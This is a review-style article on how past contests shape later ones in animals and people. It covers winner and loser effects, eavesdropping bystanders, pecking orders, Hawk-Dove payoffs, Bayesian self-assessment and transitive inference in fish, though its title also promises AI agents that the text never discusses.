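# How past fights settle later ones: winner and loser effects, eavesdropping and dominance hierarchies, in animals and among AI agents

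## What a fight leaves behind

Animals that live in groups compete for food, mates and space, and they keep meeting the same rivals. When two of them fight, the result often changes how both behave afterwards and sometimes how the rest of the group treats them. Biologists have studied these effects for about a century, first in domestic hens and later in fish, insects, other birds and mammals.

A hen that lost a fight some weeks ago may not resist when the winner walks over and takes a piece of grain from her bill. Masure and Allee (1934), in *The Social Order in Flocks of the Common Chicken and the Pigeon*, often saw pullets (young hens) lose food to a superior in this way. In 60 days of watching one flock of 13, they never saw the roles in a pair reverse.

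Nobody fought over the grain, so the old result must have survived in some form that could decide the new dispute. We call any lasting trace of this kind a stored contest outcome. It could be in any of four places, which differ in who has to remember what.

### Where the result could be

The loser herself may have changed. Defeat can leave an animal less ready to fight whoever comes next, and victory can do the reverse. A loser effect occurs when an earlier loss raises the chance of losing the next contest, and a winner effect when an earlier win raises the chance of winning it. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) also require that the next opponent be one the animal has not met before. Otherwise, nobody could tell a general reluctance to fight from an accurate memory of one stronger bird. A hen showing a loser effect would be more likely to give up her grain even to a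 stranger, and she needs no memory for individuals to do so.

The two hens may instead remember each other. This requires individual recognition, the ability to tell opponents apart and so link a past result to the right one. Stanford University's *Dominance Hierarchies* describes one hen that could recognise 27 others. Once animals know each other, this memory can outweigh appearance. Strauss and Shizuka's *The dynamics of dominance* describes an experiment on golden-crowned sparrows, whose head plumage signals dominance. Enhancing the plumage changed who dominated whom among strangers, but not among flockmates that already knew one another.

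Other birds may have been watching. Biologists call it eavesdropping when an animal learns about others' relative strength by seeing or hearing their contests. Hogue, Beaugrand and Lague (1996), in *Coherent use of information by hens observing their former dominant*, let a hen watch a stranger fight the bird that had previously dominated her. If the stranger won, the watching hen never attacked it, and she submitted readily when it attacked her. If the stranger lost, she attacked first in half of the cases and won half of the conflicts. She had no history with the stranger in either case. (Some of the gap may come from the stranger, which had itself just won or lost a fight, so even here the traces are hard to separate.)

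Finally, the group may share a rule about who gives way. The most important one here is the rank convention, under which the higher-ranked side takes the resource and the lower-ranked side yields. Unlike the other items on this list, the rule is not a trace of any particular fight. It determines how animals act on what they know about rank, and that rank need not come from their own fights. Strauss and Shizuka describe how a female spotted hyena's rank closely follows her mother's. They also mention that animals may track a group consensus about each member's position, in which case the record would be held by the group as a whole rather than by any one pair.

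In principle, changing the opponent distinguishes these. If a hen yields to everyone after a defeat, she herself has changed. If she yields only to the bird that beat her, she remembers that bird. If a third hen that saw the fight now treats the loser differently, the third hen remembers something too. In practice, a single incident rarely shows clearly which has happened, as with Masure and Allee's cockerel BR. He ranked second among 11 males when a lower-ranked male pecked his left eye shut in a fight, and he retreated. The observers removed him for two weeks. When he returned with the eye healed, he was at the bottom of the order, and even W, a male never before seen to peck another cockerel, pecked him.

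W had no part in the fight, so the memory that BR and his opponent had of each other cannot explain W's behaviour. BR may have come back more timid, or W may have watched him lose. Masure and Allee also point to the injury and to the absence itself, and we cannot tell from one bird which of these explanations is right.

### The pecking order

Much of the vocabulary for this subject goes back to Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, a Norwegian who began recording which hens pecked which when he was ten, according to *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022). He published his first paper in 1913, at 19, according to *Universality out of order* (Holme, 2022), and in 1922 he published the study that made the idea famous. He called the pattern a *Hackliste*, or pecking order. The top hen pecks all the others and none of them peck her back, while the bottom hen is pecked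 by everyone and never pecks back.

According to Schjelderup-Ebbe, a hen's place in the order depended partly on strength, but "momentary courage or luck" was frequently decisive when two birds settled their relationship. The winner then became the despot, "possibly forever but in any case for the time being". So from the beginning, researchers had to distinguish how well a bird could fight now from how its earlier fights had turned out.

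Fighting ability, which biologists call resource-holding potential (RHP), is an individual's capacity to win an all-out fight. It depends partly on size and weapons, but also on health and nutrition, so it can change quickly. In an escalated fight, neither side yields and at least one risks serious harm. Animals can judge each other without escalating, but this can also take a lot of energy. *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Grewal, Hall and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of red deer. A stag can judge a rival's strength by how fast the rival can roar, but to find out he must roar at a comparable rate himself, which exhausts both of them. An animal that can rely on the result of an earlier fight avoids the exertion of the display and the risks of another fight, provided that neither side's ability has changed much since.

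A dominance relationship is a stable pattern in which one member of a pair presses its claim and the other yields. Strauss and colleagues use the biologist Drews's definition, which requires repeated encounters, a consistent winner, and "a default yielding response of its opponent rather than escalation". On this definition, dominance is a property of the pair. A hen can dominate one bird and yield to another, so it makes little sense to call her dominant without saying over whom. Dominance also varies in degree. In Masure and Allee's pigeons, both birds in a pair pecked and both retreated at times, and in 11 of the 21 pairs of females the bird with the upper hand changed at least once during the study.

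The dominance hierarchy is the set of all these relationships in a group. It is linear if it contains no cycles, so that all members can be ranked in a single order. The flock of 13 pullets was very close to linear. In each of its 78 pairs, one hen pecked and the other did not peck back. The top seven hens ranked in a single order, and so did the bottom three. The three hens between them, labelled YY, M and Y, formed a triangle in which YY pecked M, M pecked Y, and Y pecked YY. Reversing any one of those three relationships would make the whole flock linear. The 11 cockerels were much further from linear, with six such triangles and several pairs still unsettled after 70 days.

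Near-linear orders are also common in species other than hens. Strauss and colleagues report that hierarchies across species contain fewer cycles than expected by chance, though their steepness and consistency vary a lot.

### What a ranking is worth

The Hawk–Dove game is the standard tool for calculating what such an order saves. Each of two contestants either fights for a resource (hawk) or displays and then yields if attacked (dove). This simple two-strategy version is in Maynard Smith and Parker's *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). People often trace the game to a 1973 article by Maynard Smith and Price, but Leimar and McNamara point out that the article used a different model.

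The resource is worth V, measured in reproductive success, and the loser of an escalated fight pays a cost C. The contestants are equally good fighters. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C, so each averages (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource and the dove gets nothing, though the dove also avoids injury. Two doves settle the matter without a fight and average V/2 each. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs to the animal named on the left are:

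| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

A population of doves cannot last, because a single hawk among them gets 2 per encounter where everyone else gets 1. A population of hawks has the opposite weakness: they average −1 against each other, and a lone dove does better with 0. The stable state lies in between, at the share of hawk play where both choices pay the same. Write p for that share. Then

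p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2,

and solving for p gives p = V/C. With these numbers p is one half. A hawk then averages ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = 0.5, and a dove averages ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. If hawk play drifts up to 60%, hawks average 0.2 and doves 0.4, so hawk play declines again, and a drift downwards corrects itself in the same way. Maynard Smith and Parker call a strategy of this kind evolutionarily stable, meaning that if the whole population adopts it, no rare alternative can do better. It makes no difference to the averages whether every animal plays hawk half of the time or half of the animals are permanent hawks.

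All of this depends on the harm from injury, C, being larger than the value of the prize, V. If V is larger, fighting is always the better choice, and a record of past fights is of little use. Leimar and McNamara give the example of newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony.

At p = ½, both sides play hawk in a quarter of encounters (½ × ½). These escalated fights account for the whole difference between the 1 that each animal could have averaged and the 0.5 that it gets. Every encounter yields a resource worth 2, or 1 per contestant. In each escalated fight, one contestant also loses 4. Averaged over all encounters, that is a loss of 1 per encounter, or 0.5 per contestant.

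If both members of each pair know which of them ranks higher, they can avoid fighting by following the rank convention, which is to play hawk against anyone below and dove against anyone above. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies* (Huang and Wu, 2022) builds its model on this rule. Two hawks never meet, so no encounter escalates, and the average payoff rises from 0.5 to 1. No arrangement could do better on average, since the whole resource is taken and no animal is injured. The rule is also stable within the game, because a dominant that switched to dove would get 1 instead of 2, and a subordinate that switched to hawk would average −1 instead of 0. However, each animal has to recognise its opponent. In Huang and Wu's model, animals that cannot identify each other go back to playing hawk with probability V/C, and some encounters become fights again.

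Individual hens can do better or worse than this average, because in each pair the dominant gets 2 and the subordinate gets 0. Suppose that 13 hens are ranked in a strict line and each meets all the others equally often. The top hen averages 2. The middle hen is dominant in half of her pairs and averages 1, which is still more than the 0.5 she would average with no ranking. A hen with three birds below her averages exactly 0.5, and those three average less.

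Grewal and colleagues begin with two questions that this leaves open. One is why hierarchies arise at all. The game does not explain this, because it takes the ranking as given and has no rule for who should be on top. Maynard Smith and Parker show that when a visible difference between the contestants affects neither fighting ability nor the value of the prize, the rule "escalate if A, retreat if B" is stable, and so is its reverse. Past fights are one obvious source of a ranking, but Grewal and colleagues note that real groups often go through a period of damaging fights before peace sets in.

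Another question is why a subordinate hen stops even trying to get the food. In a single encounter, she does best to yield to an opponent that is certain to fight. But the hen at the bottom of the order faces the same choice at every meal and always gets nothing, whereas in a flock without a ranking she would get an average of 0.5 per meal.

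## How winning or losing changes the next fight

To show that a defeat has caused a loser effect, an experimenter has to make an animal lose a fight and then match it against a stranger. Biologists have run this experiment in much the same form on many kinds of animals.

### Assigning the result

Lerena, Antunes and Taborsky (2021), in *The interplay between winner–loser effects and social rank in cooperatively breeding vertebrates*, staged contests between small cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika, a species that defends shelters against its neighbours. They put each focal fish, the one they were tracking, in one half of a divided tank and an unfamiliar opponent of the same sex in the other. The focal fish were 33 to 40 mm long. Those assigned to win got an opponent 2 to 3 mm shorter, and those assigned to lose got one 2 to 3 mm longer. After an hour, they removed the divider, left a single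 shelter in the middle, and filmed the contest for 20 minutes. They then separated the two fish for an hour, leaving the shelter with the winner.

In the test that followed, the focal fish met a second opponent, again with one shelter between them. The opponent was a stranger that had not recently won or lost a fight, and its length was within a millimetre of the focal fish's, so neither had a size advantage. If the first fight had no lasting effect, focal fish should win half of these tests.

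The much easier method of self-selection, in which animals fight freely and the winners and losers are tested afterwards, mixes up the effect of winning with the ability that produced the win. Suppose that half of the fish in a population are strong and half are weak, in some way that body length does not show. A strong fish beats a weak one nine times in ten, and fish of the same type beat each other half of the time. Against a random opponent, a strong fish therefore wins 70% of its fights and a weak fish 30%. If every fish fights once, strong fish make up 70% of the winners. In their next fight against a random opponent, the winners as a group will win 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, and the losers 42%. This looks like a winner effect and a loser effect, even though the first fight did not change any fish's chance of winning.

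In *The effect of brief or prolonged bouts of winning or losing*, Harrison, Vega-Trejo and Jennions describe a case in crickets where this probably happened. Males that had lost a fight produced better sperm than males that had won, as if losing had made them invest in it. The difference disappeared when experimenters later chose which males would win.

Random assignment removes most of this problem, but animals do not always win or lose as assigned. In 18 of Lerena and colleagues' 72 trials the wrong fish won the first contest, and the experimenters dropped those trials, leaving 24 tests of winners and 30 of losers. Since the design called for 36 of each, about 12 assigned winners must have lost to a smaller fish and about 6 assigned losers must have beaten a larger one. Dropping them removes some poor fighters from the winning group and some good ones from the losing group, which biases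 the results towards the expected effect. Using the same 18 fish in every condition limits this bias but does not remove it.

Experimenters can also use territory, rather than size, to fix the result of a fight. *Winner and loser effects and social rank in humans* (Smith and Dukas, 2024) describes a 1989 experiment in which Bakker and colleagues did this with male sticklebacks. They left each assigned winner in his own tank and introduced an intruder, and they put each assigned loser into another male's tank as the intruder. The assigned winners and losers then met inexperienced opponents of their own size in a new tank. In these fights, 65% of the assigned winners won again and all of the assigned losers lost again.

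A 1983 experiment by Bakker and Sevenster used almost the same method on the same species. *Winner and loser effects in humans* (Smith and Dukas, 2024) reports that the earlier winners in that experiment won all of their second fights and the earlier losers lost all but one. The size of the winner effect can differ a lot even between similar experiments, so it makes sense to look at averages over many of them.

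### How large the effects are

*Winner and loser effects* (Yan, Smith and colleagues, 2024) pooled 168 effect sizes from arachnids, crustaceans, fishes, insects, mammals and reptiles. Earlier winners won about two thirds of their later fights, and earlier losers lost about two thirds of theirs.

This differs from what biologists had long believed. Lerena and colleagues wrote in 2021 that loser effects are generally stronger and last longer than winner effects. They cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Rutte, Taborsky and Brinkhof, in which a loss cut an animal's odds of winning the next contest more than fivefold and a win nearly doubled them. Odds can make a difference look larger than it is. Odds of 1.87 to 1 on winning again correspond to winning 65% of fights, and odds of 5.56 to 1 on losing again correspond to losing 85%. As percentages, the two meta-analyses' results are almost identical for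 winners and differ only for losers.

| | Earlier winners that won again | Earlier losers that lost again |
|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues' sticklebacks | 65% | 100% |
| Lerena and colleagues' cichlids | 67% | 63% |
| Rutte and colleagues' meta-analysis | about 65% | about 85% |
| Yan and colleagues' meta-analysis | about 67% | about 67% |

(In the cichlids, winners did significantly better than losers, but neither group on its own differed significantly from an even chance.)

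The newer figure for losers is probably the better one, since Yan and colleagues could draw on eighteen more years of experiments. But the two effects can be equal on average and still differ within a species. In *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, Perkes and Laskowski (2025) read the same meta-analysis as showing that some species have stronger winner effects and others stronger loser effects, with no general tendency either way. Some species do not show the usual effects. *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* reports that the result of a male's first contest had no detectable influence on his second. *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly* reports that male olive fruit flies that had lost twice fought harder and longer than inexperienced males and won more often, which is the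 opposite of a loser effect.

Whether the winner or loser effect looks stronger can also depend on what the experimenter measures. Hsu, Earley and Wolf (2006) conclude in their review, *Modulation of aggressive behaviour by fighting experience*, that losing makes animals less willing to enter a contest, while winning makes them more willing to escalate one. *The winner and loser effect*, an experiment on killifish, tested how fish responded to an opponent's challenge. Earlier wins made the fish more likely to attack back and eventually to escalate to physical fighting. Earlier losses had no detectable effect on these responses, but 59 of 153 fish had retreated at once when challenged, which left fewer fights in which to detect an effect.

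Yan and colleagues also found no significant difference between experiments that assigned wins and losses at random and experiments that let the animals sort themselves. This is only partly reassuring about the older literature, because the bias in the example above was 8 percentage points, and a difference of that size would be easy to miss among experiments on such different animals. Yan and colleagues still advise against self-selection.

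### What the first fight could have changed

A beaten animal may lose again for three main reasons. It may have lowered its estimate of its own fighting ability, and so give up sooner. Its body or brain may have changed, for example through a fall in hormone levels. Or its new opponent may detect that it has recently lost, and fight harder.

These explanations can all be true at once, because an animal has to hold an estimate of its own strength somewhere, and a hormone level or the strength of a connection in the brain could hold it. It is easier to test whether a beaten animal has become a worse fighter or merely tries less hard. Hsu and colleagues conclude that past experience matters less once a contest has escalated to physical fighting. If defeat made animals worse fighters, the effect should be clearest in all-out fights, so this finding suggests that past fights mostly change an animal's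 willingness to fight. Injury and exhaustion can also weaken an animal, which is one reason to let it rest before the test.

The opponent's role is less clear. Lerena and colleagues mention an experiment in which winning made *Peromyscus* mice behave less like losers and made their later opponents behave more like losers. The opponents might have smelled or seen some sign of the earlier victory. Or they might just have reacted to the winner's unusually confident attacks, in which case the effect still came from a change in the winner's behavior.

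Lerena and colleagues' experiment partly tests whether opponents respond to a fish's rank, which this species can recognise by sight and smell. Before each first contest, the experimenters housed the focal fish for a day and a half with a fish about 30% larger or smaller, so that the focal fish became subordinate or dominant without a serious fight. If opponents had recognised this rank and acted on it, dominant fish should have won more of the later tests. They did not, although with only 54 tests the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

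### Estimating one's own strength

Perkes and Laskowski model an animal that can see its opponent's size but is unsure of its own, where "size" stands for any lasting trait that helps win fights. After each contest, the animal updates its estimate of its own size using Bayes' theorem, which combines its earlier belief with how likely the result would have been at each possible size.

The fish in the earlier example are enough to see how this works. A young fish does not know whether it is strong or weak and gives each a probability of 0.5. It then beats an opponent about which it knows nothing. A strong fish would win such a fight with probability 0.7 and a weak fish with probability 0.3, so the overall chance of a win was 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. The fish should now believe that

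P(strong | win) = P(win | strong) × P(strong) / P(win) = 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.7.

The contestant's expected chance of winning the next fight is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 after a win and 0.42 after a loss.

These numbers match the ones from self-selection because, in both cases, winners tend to be strong. Experimenters have to remove this bias, but it also means that a win gives a fish in the wild useful information about its own strength. When an experimenter decides the result by choosing a fish's opponent, the winner still behaves afterwards as if it had learned that it was strong.

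A change in belief affects the next fight only if it changes behaviour. In Perkes and Laskowski's model, each animal puts in effort equal to its believed chance of winning, and its performance is 70% size and 30% effort. Take two fish of size 50 on a scale of 100. One has no experience and puts in an effort of 0.5, so its performance is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. The other has just won and puts in 0.58, so its performance is 0.524. In the model, the fish with the lower performance wins with probability

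½ × (lower performance / higher performance)^6.3,

which here is ½ × (0.5 / 0.524)^6.3, or about 0.37. The earlier winner therefore wins 63% of the time, although the two fish are equally large. An earlier loser puts in 0.42, performs at 0.476, and loses 63% of the time. We chose the starting probabilities for easy arithmetic, so the closeness to the two thirds in the meta-analysis is no evidence for the model. But it does show that a fairly small change in belief is enough to produce effects of about the right size.

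The size of the change should depend on how surprising the result was, which Perkes and Laskowski call the discrepancy effect. If our fish has no experience and beats an opponent that it knows to be strong, it should raise its estimate of the probability that it is strong from 0.5 to 0.83, because a weak fish would have won such a fight only one time in ten. If it beats a weak opponent, it should raise the estimate only to 0.64. This complicates experiments that assign a win by supplying a smaller opponent, because an animal that allows for the opponent's size will learn less from that win than from beating an equal.

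A result should also matter less to an animal that already has a long record. Suppose our fish has won three times against random opponents. It now puts its probability of being strong at 0.93 and expects to win 67% of its fights. One loss lowers this to 64%, whereas the same loss would take a fish with no record from 50% to 42%. Perkes and Laskowski found this certainty effect in their simulations too, including in animals whose wins and losses balanced out. Their model has a full range of sizes, so an animal can become confident that it is average.

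A simpler learning rule could also produce both effects if it were made sensitive to an opponent's size or to the number of past fights. The test is therefore better at casting doubt on Bayesian updating than at confirming it. If experimenters found that neither surprise nor experience mattered, Bayesian updating would be an unlikely explanation.

Fawcett and Johnstone (2010), in *Learning your own strength*, had earlier used a model of this kind to predict how winner and loser effects change with age. Each animal in their model is either strong or weak and plays either hawk or dove. Young animals have the most to gain from finding out that they are strong, because they can use the knowledge for longer, so they should start out aggressive. A win can then make them only slightly more aggressive, while a loss can make them much less so, which is why losing should matter more than winning at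 this age. Both effects should change as the animal gains experience. Some animals in this model lose a few fights and play dove from then on, because by always yielding they never find out whether they would have won. In Perkes and Laskowski's model, animals usually recover from bad luck, because even a half-hearted contestant sometimes wins and can learn from it.

There is little evidence on age. *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs* reports that in young pigs losing influenced escalation more than winning did, as predicted. However, the experiment compared winners only with losers, not with inexperienced pigs. The burying beetles showed no effect of age or experience, but they barely showed winner or loser effects, so there was little for age to modify. Perkes and Laskowski add that young animals do not seem consistently more aggressive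 than adults, although they play-fight a lot.

Experience does seem to matter in killifish, but simple updating wouldn't explain the pattern. *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence* describes 480 staged contests, in which a win or loss the day before had more influence on fish that had lost a month earlier than on fish that had won. In the arithmetic above, an old win and an old loss are equally informative, so a recent result should affect both groups equally.

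### Hormones and brain circuits

Oliveira, Silva and Canario (2009), in *Why do winners keep winning?*, tested whether androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone, carry the effect from one fight to the next. In the cichlid fish they studied, androgen levels rise in winners and fall in losers. The researchers gave winners a drug that blocks androgens, gave losers extra androgen, and then let both fight again.

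The treated winners won only 44% of their second fights, which is no better than chance. A later review, *Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain*, puts the success of winners without the drug at about 90%, so blocking the hormone removed the whole winner effect. Losers given extra androgen won 19% of their second fights, which was not a significant improvement. The two effects therefore appear to have different causes in this fish. The winner effect seems to require a rise in androgens, whereas the loser effect does not come simply from having too little of the hormone.

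The same mechanism cannot explain winner effects in every species. In killifish, according to *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states*, hormone levels did not change systematically after wins and losses, though a fish's hormonal state did affect how strongly it responded to them. Other substances are involved in invertebrates. *Aminergic Control of Social Status in Crayfish Agonistic Encounters* reports that inexperienced crayfish tended to beat larger opponents after an injection of serotonin and to lose to smaller ones after one of octopamine. Yet octopamine is involved in the winner effect in crickets, according to *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*. If the same chemical can help produce opposite effects in two species, a hormonal explanation that holds for one animal may not hold for another.

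In mice, researchers have traced part of the effect to a connection from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the medial prefrontal cortex near the front. The main evidence comes from experiments that Zhou and colleagues published in 2017. They used the tube test, in which two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends and one has to back out. As *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* describes, some neurons in the prefrontal cortex fired more when a mouse pushed or resisted, but not when it retreated.

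This alone would show only that the neurons are active during effort, but winning also altered the connection from the thalamus. According to *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, when the researchers stimulated this connection with optogenetics, a technique for activating chosen neurons with light, the mice won contests and rose in rank. *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior* reports that high-frequency stimulation, which strengthens the synapses, raised a mouse's rank, and low-frequency stimulation, which weakens them, lowered it.

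These experiments come close to showing a complete causal chain, in which winning changes a connection and the changed connection makes further wins more likely. But a rise in rank changes a mouse's relations with members of its own group, while a winner effect in the strict sense has to appear against a stranger. *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit* (Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) helps to close this gap by studying competition between male mice that did not know each other. It found that a related circuit through the same part of the thalamus became stronger in high-ranking males and weaker in low-ranking ones.

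None of this rules out self-assessment. A connection that grows stronger with each win and weaker with each loss could be how a mouse keeps a running estimate of its own strength. Experimenters could test this by checking whether the connection changes more after a surprising win than after an expected one.

### Winning and losing in people

Studies of judo and tennis suggested winner and loser effects in humans, but studies of football did not. None of these studies could assign who won, so a player who won twice may simply have been in better form that day. Smith and Dukas therefore ran two randomised experiments with university students.

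In one of them, 219 students played the shooter game *Overwatch*. The experimenters told them that they would play two rounds against two different people in other rooms. In fact both opponents were computer programs. In the first round, half of the students faced an easy opponent and half a difficult one. A round lasted 15 minutes, or until one side had eliminated the other 40 times, and a player's score was the number of eliminations made minus the number suffered. Assigned winners averaged about +21 and assigned losers about −20. In the second round everyone faced an opponent of moderate difficulty, adjusted only for how much the player had played such games before. The assigned winners scored significantly higher. Smith and Dukas give the effect size as d = 0.25, where d normally means the difference between two averages in standard deviations. (Their test statistic, F = 13.3 with 219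 players, would normally go with a d of nearly 0.5, so the effect may be larger than this figure suggests.)

In the other experiment, 166 students took a reading comprehension test without an opponent. Half answered questions about easy passages and half about difficult ones. The first group got 80% right, and the experimenters told them they were in the top tenth of test takers. The second group got 39% right and were told they were in the bottom tenth. Everyone then read the same two passages of moderate difficulty. The group that had started with the easy passages did slightly better on these, with a reported effect size of 0.16. The effect did not differ significantly between men and women in either experiment.

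The game's program could not detect whether a player had just won or lost, so the difference must have been in the players. No group had a neutral first round, so we cannot tell whether winning helped, losing hurt, or both. The first rounds also differed in more than their result. Players who spent 15 minutes being shot by a difficult opponent may have had less useful practice, and players who worked through two hard passages may have been more tired.

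The experiments are even weaker evidence about aggression. The players risked no injury and could not yield, whereas much of the effect in animals comes from contestants that retreat early or decline to fight. Smith and Dukas measured how well people performed, and a person can play worse after a defeat without becoming more willing to back down. The effect was similar but smaller in the reading test, which involved no aggression, so the cause could be something as general as confidence or mood. Neither experiment shows whether a person who has lost one dispute will give way in the next.

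## What bystanders learn by watching fights

Winner and loser effects change only the animals that fought. In a group, though, others often see or hear a fight and may later have to deal with the winner. Hogue and colleagues' hens seemed to learn from watching a stranger fight, but the experiment could not rule out that the stranger itself had changed.

### Separating watching from everything else

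In an eavesdropping experiment, a bystander that has never fought either contestant watches them fight, then meets the winner or the loser. If bystanders are more careful with winners, they may have learned who is stronger. However, a winner effect could make winners more intimidating even to an animal that saw nothing, so experimenters also test control animals that did not see the fights. If only the animals that watched treat winners and losers differently, the difference must come from watching.

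Watching a fight may also excite an animal. An excited bystander might attack more than usual, but it should do so whichever contestant it meets. A change in bystanders' behavior after seeing a fight is therefore not enough to show that they learned something about the contestants.

In *A nocturnal rail with a simple territorial call eavesdrops on interactions*, Wojas, Podkowa and Osiejuk (2018) used loudspeakers to simulate a fight between two strangers 100 m from a territorial male corncrake, a secretive bird that calls at night. The recording ended with the sounds of the fight, the loser flying off, and a minute of calls from the winner. They did this with 48 males, and another 27 heard two strangers calling without a fight. About eight minutes later, they played the calls of one of the two strangers inside the listener's territory.

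The contestants were recordings, so the fight could not have changed them. Males that had heard a fight responded more strongly to the intruder than males that had heard only calling, but they responded about equally to winners and losers. They had also been much more agitated during the fight, averaging about 2.5 on a scale of aggressive response from 0 to 6, against 0.4 for the control males. Ten of them attacked the loudspeakers. They may still have been agitated when the intruder arrived. Wojas and colleagues call this eavesdropping, which is true in a broad sense, but the result gives no evidence that the birds learned which stranger was stronger.

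### Fish that watched

In *Know thine enemy*, Oliveira, McGregor and Latruffe (1998) gave male Siamese fighting fish the comparison that the corncrakes failed. Each bystander watched one pair of males fight while another pair fought out of his sight, then met the winners and losers. Bystanders took longer to approach the winner of a fight they had watched than the loser, and longer to start displaying at him. They made no such distinction between fish that had fought out of sight, so winners had not become visibly more intimidating, at least to a male that had missed the fight. General excitement cannot explain the result either, because bystanders treated two fish from the same fight differently.

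Earley and Dugatkin (2002) studied green swordtails, small freshwater fish in which larger males tend to win fights. Some bystanders watched a fight through clear glass, some watched through a one-way mirror, and some were behind an opaque partition and saw nothing. A bystander behind clear glass can also display at the contestants, who may learn something about him. The one-way mirror prevented this by letting the bystander see the contestants without being seen.

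Swordtails that had watched a fight were less likely than those behind the opaque partition to attack the winner, escalate against him or beat him. This probably spared some of them a losing fight, but it doesn't show whether eavesdropping reduces the total amount of fighting. Watchers were also more wary of losers that had escalated or held out than of losers that had given up quickly.

These fish didn't treat all losers alike, so they seem to have remembered something about the fight itself as well as who won. That makes sense, because an animal that loses narrowly is probably a better fighter than one that flees at once. Bystanders could get this information from the signals that fish give during a fight. According to *Information and aggression in fishes* (2004), these signals are generally related both to how far the fight escalates and to who eventually wins.

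The opaque partition is an imperfect control because it hid the future opponent as well as the fight. *The Effects of Proportional Processing and Multiple Opponents on Contest Assessment* mentions that a swordtail fights differently if he has merely seen his opponent beforehand, outside any contest. The comparison between stubborn and quick losers avoids this problem, since those bystanders had all seen their future opponent. But it has another weakness, because a stubborn loser may be a tougher opponent for any fish, including one that never saw him fight.

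A bystander's own history can also affect what it learns from a fight. In *Social dominance modulates eavesdropping in zebrafish*, experimenters first gave bystanders experience of being dominant or subordinate, then let some of them watch a fight through a one-way mirror. Only dominant bystanders that had seen the fight paid more attention to the loser afterwards.

### Ranking rivals that never met

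All of these bystanders learned about an animal by watching it fight, but they could learn more by combining the results of several fights. Transitive inference means concluding that A beats C from knowing that A beats B and B beats C. As Vasconcelos (2008) points out in *Transitive inference in non-human animals*, an animal that cannot do this has to learn about every pair separately. A group of n animals contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a flock of 13 hens has 78. If the hens form a linear hierarchy, the 12 fights between neighbours in rank are enough to work out the rest.

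In *Fish can infer social rank by observation alone* (2007), Grosenick, Clement and Fernald tested for this ability in *Astatotilapia burtoni*, a cichlid from Lake Tanganyika whose males fight over territories. According to Stanford's account, *Fish can determine their social rank by observation alone, study finds* (2007), the bystander was in the central compartment of a square tank, surrounded by five males of equal size, A to E, that he had never met. The experimenters arranged the fights so that he always saw A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E. Lloyd's *Fish Capable of Human-like Logic* reports dozens of fights over 11 days.

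A dominant male of this species has a black stripe through the eye, which fades for a few minutes when he loses. The experimenters identified the loser by the fading and waited for the stripe to return before testing, so that all five rivals looked like winners. They then put the bystander between two of them and recorded which one he approached first and how long he stayed, because earlier experiments had shown that bystanders spend more time near the rival they perceive as weaker.

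The researchers tested eight bystanders. The fish preferred E to A, and most preferred D to B. The researchers repeated the choices in a tank of a different shape. They told The Daily Cardinal (*one fish two fish dumb fish dead fish*, 2007) that this prevented the fish from relying on where each rival had been.

The preference for E over A shows little. A had won all of his fights and E had lost all of his, so a bystander could choose correctly just by avoiding a fish it had only seen win. B and D are harder to tell apart, because each had beaten one rival and lost to another, and the bystander had never seen them fight each other. Vasconcelos explains that this is why the test needs at least five animals. With four, every pair that has not already fought includes the top animal or the bottom one. Their equal records also make it less likely that the fights had changed B and D themselves.

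Even so, a bystander could prefer D without reasoning that B beats C and C beats D. It had seen B with A, which always won, and D with E, which always lost. If it associated B with A's wins and D with E's losses, D would seem weaker than B. Psychologists call this value transfer.

Another possibility is that the fish learns from each result according to how surprising it is. Suppose that it keeps one score for each rival, and that every score starts at 50. Before a fight, it gives the eventual winner a chance of winning of

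p = ½ + (winner's score − loser's score)/200.

After the fight, the bystander moves 20 × (1 − p) points from the loser's score to the winner's, so an expected result changes the scores little. To keep the example simple, it updates all the scores together after each round of four fights.

In the first round, every fight looks even, and each winner gains 10 points. B, C and D each win one fight and lose one, so they remain at 50. In the second round, A's win over B is slightly less surprising because A now has 60 points, so B loses only 9 points to A. B still gains 10 from C. D loses 10 points to C and gains only 9 from E.

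| Score after | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Round 2 | 69 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 31 |
| Round 3 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 50 | 47.3 | 22.8 |

A fish with these scores would pass the B–D test, although it has never compared B with D or reasoned step by step from one to the other. Vasconcelos argues that explanations like this one, based on each animal's history of reward, fit the evidence better than explanations based on reasoning. Most of that evidence comes from animals trained with rewards. The cichlids received none, but a fish might learn from seeing a rival win much as other animals learn from rewards.

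Keeping scores and working out the order lead to different predictions, although whether keeping scores counts as inference depends partly on the definition, since a list of scores is already a ranking. After round 3, one more win over E would take D to about 55 points, ahead of B. A fish that kept scores would then rank D above B, while a fish that had worked out the order would ignore the win because it already knew that D beats E. A list of scores also cannot represent a cycle, such as the triangle among Masure and Allee's hens, because it would get at least one of the three relationships wrong.

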